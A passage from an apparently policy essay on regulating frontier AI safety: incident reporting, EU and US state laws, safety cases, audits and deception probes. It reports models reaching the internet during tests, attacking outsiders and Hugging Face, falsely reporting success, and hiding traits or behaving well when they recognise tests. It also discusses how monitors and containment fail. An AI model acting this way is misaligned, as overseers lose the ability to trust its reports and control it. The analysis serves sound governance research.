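Underreporting is a harder problem, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic published a review on 30 July 2026 of incidents in which its models reached the live internet during tests. The earliest happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, knew that the machines were connected until additional monitoring revealed it. An official count of April's incidents would therefore have missed that one until the summer.

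Differences in detection rates can reverse a ranking of companies by reported incidents. Suppose two companies have the same amount of use. The first has 100 incidents and detects 90% of them, so it reports 90. The second has 300 and detects 20%, so it reports 60. A regulator who set fines by the number of reports would fine the first company more, even though it is safer and detects a larger share of its incidents, and would give both companies a reason to monitor less.

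A car crash is hard to miss, but when an agent skips a check and reports success, the only evidence may be a log that nobody reads. Before a regulator could limit incident rates, it would need an independent estimate of the share of incidents each company detects. That estimate might come from planted cases or from outside reviewers who read a random sample of logs. Until then, incident reports are better used to find out what went wrong than to rank companies.

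### The quantities against the five requirements

| Quantity | Defined quantity | Same answer in different hands | Link to harm | Check in ordinary use | Room to tighten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Yes, if the rule fixes the attempts, attacks and judge | Partly, since judges differ | Good for misuse | Yes, through the product on sale | Yes, but low rates need many attempts |
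| Expert time or cost to break safeguards | Yes | Weak, since it depends on the attacker | Good until someone publishes the method | Yes, through the product on sale | Yes |
| AILuminate grade | Yes | Fairly good with the same judges | Weak for attackers and agents | No | Some, by changing the reference |
| Monitoring coverage | Yes, if the company lists every use | Good | Weak alone | Only from inside | None after 100% |
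| Monitor's detection rate | Only for planted misbehaviour | Weak, since difficulty varies | Strong | Partly, from inside | Yes |
| Stop time | Yes | Good | Partial, since detection comes first | Yes, with drills from inside | Yes |
| Monitorability scores | Partly, through proxies | Not yet established | Plausible | Little so far | Yes, but models are getting worse |
| Incident rate | Only with an agreed unit of use | Weak, since detection varies | Direct | Yes | Yes, but underreporting also lowers it |

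## How AI safety is regulated without an agreed number

The European Union and three American states have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models, even though no quantity yet meets all five requirements. Numbers in these laws determine which companies are covered, how fast they must report an accident and the maximum penalty for a violation. None of the numbers limits how often a model may deceive its users or how easily a criminal may get past its safeguards.

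### The EU's four duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act sets four extra requirements for models trained with at least 10^25 operations and for smaller models that the EU's AI Office singles out. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

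The AI Act requires the evaluation to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not supply a procedure. The procedure carmakers were given specified even the room temperature. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, gives more detail. Under the Code, developers sort risks into tiers and decide for themselves which tiers are acceptable.

The Code also calls for outside evaluators, but a company can skip them if its model is similar to one that already counts as safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Similarity is a weak reason for an exemption. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders several times as often as its predecessor, although OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was better behaved.

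The most exact numbers in the Code are deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### One template for three states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Their main duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk (*California SB 53*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

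The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and the safeguards it then applies. The law lets the company choose both, so this requirement is a management-based rule like those that meat plants follow.

SB 53 comes closest to a limit in its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm has to be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the definition gives no number for the likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". If one model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident in a year and another had a 1 in 1 million chance, a company could not tell from the definition whether either risk was material.

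The law also covers one alignment failure, in which a model deceives the company to get round its controls or monitoring. The company must report this within 15 days if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. From 2027 the state's emergency office will publish yearly totals of reported incidents. The law doesn't require the office to publish how much companies used their models, so a rising total could mean worse models, more use or better detection.

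New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same pattern as California's law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely tracks the other states' definitions and thresholds. A company can therefore use much the same paperwork to satisfy several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU's in one document, using risk tiers that OpenAI defined.

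### What an Illinois auditor can check

Illinois went further than the other two states by becoming the first to require an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version of the bill passed by the first chamber, includes some protections for the auditor's independence. The auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can read unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework.

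The bill requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors have detailed standards of that name and a common unit, money. Safety auditors have no such unit, so what they can check depends on what the company promised. If a framework commits the company to 200 hours of expert attacks on each new model's safeguards, the auditor can check the timesheets. If it commits the company only to "appropriate" testing, the auditor has little to check. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, although the law requires them to publish these documents, so everyone can see how vague they are.

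### Releases that depend on unpublished criteria

The US federal government has no equivalent law, but in 2026 it began to influence which models companies release. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The White House then considered an order under which companies would release powerful models only "after they've been proven safe", as the economic adviser Kevin Hassett put it. That would have been close to affirmative safety. The June order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

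On 12 June, however, the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

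The one advantage of secrecy is that a company can't tune a model to pass a test it hasn't seen. A government can keep that advantage by hiding only the questions and publishing the pass mark, as MLCommons does with AILuminate. When EPA suspended the 1975 limits for cars, it published interim limits, so every engineer knew what to aim for. An AI developer whose model the government holds back may not know what to fix.

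| Rules | Main duty | Numbers in the rules | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, keep it secure | 10^25 operations; 2 to 15 days to report incidents | The developer |
| California | Write, follow and publish a framework | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue; 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage; 15 days to report incidents | The developer |
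| New York | As in California | As in California, but 72 hours to report incidents | The developer |
| Illinois | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Same thresholds; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer, with an auditor checking that it keeps its word |
| US federal practice | Voluntary early access, and obedience to any directive | No published safety threshold | Officials, case by case |

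### Safety cases

Companies and researchers increasingly propose using a written argument, called a safety case, in place of a measured limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written them. The writers start with one main claim, such as "this model will not escape its test environment", and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

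A safety case can combine evidence that has no common unit, such as an attack success rate, the stop time measured in a drill and an engineer's reasoning about a firewall. This makes it well suited to measures that are informative but too rough to serve as limits. Its weak point is the word "acceptably". In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for applying the method to AI, "safe enough" means that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

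On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover the training of a model as well as its release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the contents. The case has to cover three layers of protection:

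- Alignment training should make the model unlikely to misbehave. Among other things, AI agents look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating and repair them, and the company tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment should stop a model that does misbehave from reaching anything outside its test environment. Staff keep attacking the environment to find holes, and they store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
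- Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. After a serious incident, the company is to publish its findings.

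These procedures are sensible, and the dissenting report is a better check on wishful thinking than most companies have. But the guidelines that 卜 describes set no maximum risk, so the reviewers can't say whether a run passed narrowly or easily. Everyone with a veto also works for the company.

Giving each layer a failure rate would be of limited help, because multiplying the rates assumes the layers fail independently. A model that understands its surroundings well enough to defeat one layer may be able to defeat all three.

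OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A nuclear engineer can reuse much of the last reactor's safety case because the physics stays the same, but an argument that one AI model is safe may not hold for its successor.

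### Comparing the claims with the access to check them

Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) argue in a position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that the problem affects AI governance generally. They compare what laws and guidelines assume about AI models with what outside evaluators can check. They examine 21 documents in the same way, including the EU's AI Act, voluntary codes, a United Nations resolution and AI companies' own frameworks.

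1. They identified what the document requires and what would have to be true of a model for the requirement to mean anything.
2. They noted what evidence the document accepts, such as test results or a company's report.
3. They placed that evidence on a five-step scale of access. The lowest step is putting questions to the model. The higher ones add the company's documents, then partial access to the model's internals, then everything, and finally the powers of a state.
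4. They compared this with the access that AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

A green rating means that outsiders can routinely verify a document's claims. Amber means that they could do so partly or with better access, and red means that they would need access that evaluators don't currently have. Sixteen documents were amber and three were red: the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The count of reds in the paper's text is four, apparently because SB 1047 is listed twice. The United Nations resolution got no rating. Only Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, was partly green, because its tests can support most of its claims, such as those about how a system handles specified inputs.

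One of the paper's examples comes from the AI Act. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the Act doesn't say how accurate the interpretation has to be or how to check it. A developer could comply by supplying a coloured diagram of which words the model attended to, even if the diagram didn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

The ratings are less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the legal text. They list the same level of access for SB 53 as for the AI Act's duties on the largest models, yet rate SB 53 red and the AI Act's duties amber. They rate SB 53 red because they read into it a claim that models have no hidden objectives. The law requires a company to summarise its risk assessments, and a company could comply by truthfully reporting that it couldn't rule out such objectives. They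 also treat SB 53 as having no civil penalties, but Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) records one that the state's Attorney General enforces.

A model that hides a trait throughout testing produces the same test record as a model that never had the trait, so no amount of such testing can show that a model has, for example, no hidden objectives. Tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability or put a bound on a specified kind of bias. Records of ordinary use could reveal a hidden trait, as they did for Volkswagen, if the model stops hiding it after release, but they would not help with a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

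### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu think evidence from a model's internals could fill part of the gap. They cite an experiment in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false alarm rate matters when deception is rare. If 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe would catch about 970 of the 1,000 deceptive answers in a million. It would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1 in 11 flagged answers would be deceptive.

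They propose a voluntary trial with pass marks fixed in advance. A company would make a narrow claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of internal evidence:

- A probe has to detect from the model's internal activity whether a prompt calls for refusal. Given one prompt that does and one that doesn't, it should rank them correctly at least 95% of the time.
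- Disabling the parts of the model that supposedly produce the refusals has to reduce them by a set amount.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the training created or strengthened the mechanism.

An outside verifier would repeat all three inside a sealed computing environment that protects the company's secrets. The verifier would have a fixed amount of computing time, about one day on a single advanced chip, and would publish the result whatever it was.

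Seth and Sankarapu's proposal has a defined quantity, a procedure and a threshold, which none of the laws do. But its numbers measure how good the evidence is for a claim about the model, not how much harm the model does. The paper acknowledges that a company could also train a model to have internals that pass a probe. The full procedure isn't yet practical for the largest models, since sealed environments can handle parts of it for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters but not for those above 405 billion. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to demand narrower claims, which seems right in any case.

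### Steinhardt's case for measurement

Jacob Steinhardt of the research lab Transluce argues that regulators can't regulate what they can't measure, so technically skilled people should build the measuring tools. His examples come mostly from other industries. After satellites made it possible to trace methane leaks to individual oil and gas sites, the EU required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Continuous monitoring of carbon dioxide from industrial plants made carbon markets possible. Testing cars on laboratory rollers gave repeatable measurements of fuel efficiency, which made American fuel economy standards possible.

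The same argument implies that AI rules such as the AI Act's duty to evaluate are hard to enforce while developers largely choose how to measure their own systems. Steinhardt wants standard tests that anyone can repeat, and public scores for traits such as deception and flattery, so that companies compete on those scores as carmakers came to compete on fuel efficiency.

Testing cars on rollers in laboratories made fuel economy standards feasible, because without it carmakers and regulators would have argued about every result. But the tests were not enough to get the standards passed. Laboratories had been running such tests for years before Congress passed the standards in 1975, after an oil embargo had made fuel a political issue.

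The analogy is also incomplete because everyone already agreed on what a gallon and a mile were, so the rollers only made the driving repeatable. Even with a standard test for deception, researchers would still have to agree on what counts as deception.

Regulators can sometimes enforce a safety rule without measuring the harm it prevents, so the claim that nobody can regulate what they can't measure is too strong if taken literally. Steinhardt's own examples include pasteurisation, which he credits with cutting typhoid once it became cheap enough for governments to require. An inspector can enforce that rule by checking that the dairy heats its milk properly, without tracing typhoid cases to each bottle. The rule works because someone had already shown that heating kills the bacteria. Alignment has no technique with that sort of record, so a design standard that requires one isn't yet an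 easy alternative to measurement, but it could become possible if researchers found such a technique.

### Whether a process rule can get stricter

Defenders of process rules argue that even if nobody can measure a risk, a government can make companies look for it, write down what they will do and report what goes wrong. Gasser and colleagues favour rules about decisions and evidence for this reason. Such rules also have plenty to improve. CSIS cites a 2025 review in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Even without a unit of alignment, a law could require the other four to do this testing.

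Lawmakers can tighten process rules quickly. New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois added a yearly audit less than ten months after California's governor signed SB 53. Lawmakers can also loosen rules or give up on stricter versions. The New York and California bills both required outside evaluation at some stage, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bills became law. SB 1047 included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York does.

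These changes made companies report sooner and accept more inspection, but they didn't require a safer model. When Congress cut permitted hydrocarbon emissions by 90%, a carmaker could comply only by building a cleaner car, but an AI company can file a report five times as fast without changing its model.

SB 53 could raise the standard without a new law, because frameworks must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and those can improve. But this requirement follows the industry's pace, whereas a technology-forcing standard is meant to set it. The law also lets a company weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, while carmakers had no power to change the limit of 0.41 grams per mile themselves.

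An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies set the thresholds instead of companies. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and would have the agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

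Biosafety levels are an encouraging precedent because they don't depend on measuring the chance of a leak. Officials assign a level based on how dangerous the germ is, and the level determines the equipment and procedures. With a similar scale for AI, the government could raise the requirements at each level as safeguards improved, and companies would know what to build. The scale would still need tests of what a model can do, which are easier than tests of what it tends to do. It would also need safeguards known to work, but AISI's testers have found weaknesses in every system they have tried.

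### Proof without a test

Some critics think safety cases would give officials or auditors too much discretion. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape control. He argues that nobody yet knows what a convincing safety argument would look like for a model powerful enough to do serious damage. The auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue.

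He thinks the most likely result is a stamp of approval for dangerous models. He also worries that regulators could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, or pause development for too long. Regulation could be either too lenient or too strict because, without a test to determine the answer, the outcome depends on who is judging and what pressure they are under.

Read strictly, the same rule would amount to a ban, since no company could meet it. The federal government's actions in 2026 fit the prediction about discretion better. Officials blocked two models, and less than three weeks later Anthropic could offer them again. There was no published standard that the models had first failed and then met. This is only one episode, and it arose under export-control law, so it doesn't show how a regulator with expert staff and a duty to explain its decisions would behave.

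Other industries suggest that discretion can work within limits. Nuclear and aviation regulators rely heavily on judgement, but they apply it to systems whose failures are comparatively well understood. Seth and Sankarapu point out that physics or chemistry also limits the conditions in which aircraft and medical devices operate. An official who rejects an aircraft's safety case can usually say which test or calculation fell short. The critics are therefore right about current AI models, but their objection should weaken as evaluators learn how models fail. Until then, OpenAI's plan for shared checkpoints would face the same difficulty. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that the plan also includes limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. Those limits would need their own measure.

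Westover prefers rules that don't require anyone to judge a model's safety. One is a lag that would bar companies from using a model for AI research until six months after it was made. Another is a cap on the computing power they use for that research, perhaps at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. The lag is measured in months, a unit nobody disputes, and a legislature could lengthen it from six to nine.

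A lag would be harder to enforce than it sounds, because companies keep adjusting models after the first training run and would argue about when a model was "made". Inspectors would also need to see what happens inside the company. Like a cap on compute, a lag treats safe and unsafe models of the same age alike. Westover accepts this because he thinks the need to slow down is too urgent to wait for a science of risk assessment. Someone who thinks the danger is less immediate has much less reason to accept it.

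### What a court could decide

Judges would easily identify some violations of the state laws, such as failing to publish a framework or to report an incident within 72 hours. They would find it harder to decide whether a company had violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its framework or by making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that shows how a dispute about compliance could go. The highest danger level in OpenAI's own risk policy is "Critical". Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had reached this level because they worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI didn't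 answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a thorough review.

In a lawsuit over such a case, the judge would have to interpret a definition that the defendant wrote and can rewrite. Courts regularly interpret contracts that one party drafted, and they often read unclear wording against that party. But a company that expects to be sued can define its highest level so narrowly that no model ever reaches it. The carmakers in *International Harvester* could argue only about whether they could meet 0.41 grams per mile, because Congress had fixed the size of the cut.

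SB 53 does not penalise a company for a misleading statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Courts are used to deciding what is reasonable, usually by consulting experts and looking at what similar companies do. A company that told the public its model was safe after running no tests would probably lose, but one that ran the usual tests, got good results and turned out to be wrong would probably win, even if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The law would therefore punish carelessness and dishonesty, as intended, without a court deciding whether the model was safe enough.

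The penalties are small for companies of this size. In Illinois a repeat violation costs at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Having to hand over internal documents during a lawsuit may hurt a developer more, because the documents could show the public and rival companies how it made its decisions.

A company could also go to court to challenge an official who held back its model. American judges generally ask whether the agency followed the law and gave a reasoned explanation based on evidence, rather than deciding the technical questions themselves. EPA lost in 1973 under that standard. An agency could defend its decision with a published threshold and test results. If its criteria were unpublished, it would have to explain them for the first time in court or ask the judges to defer to it on grounds of national security.
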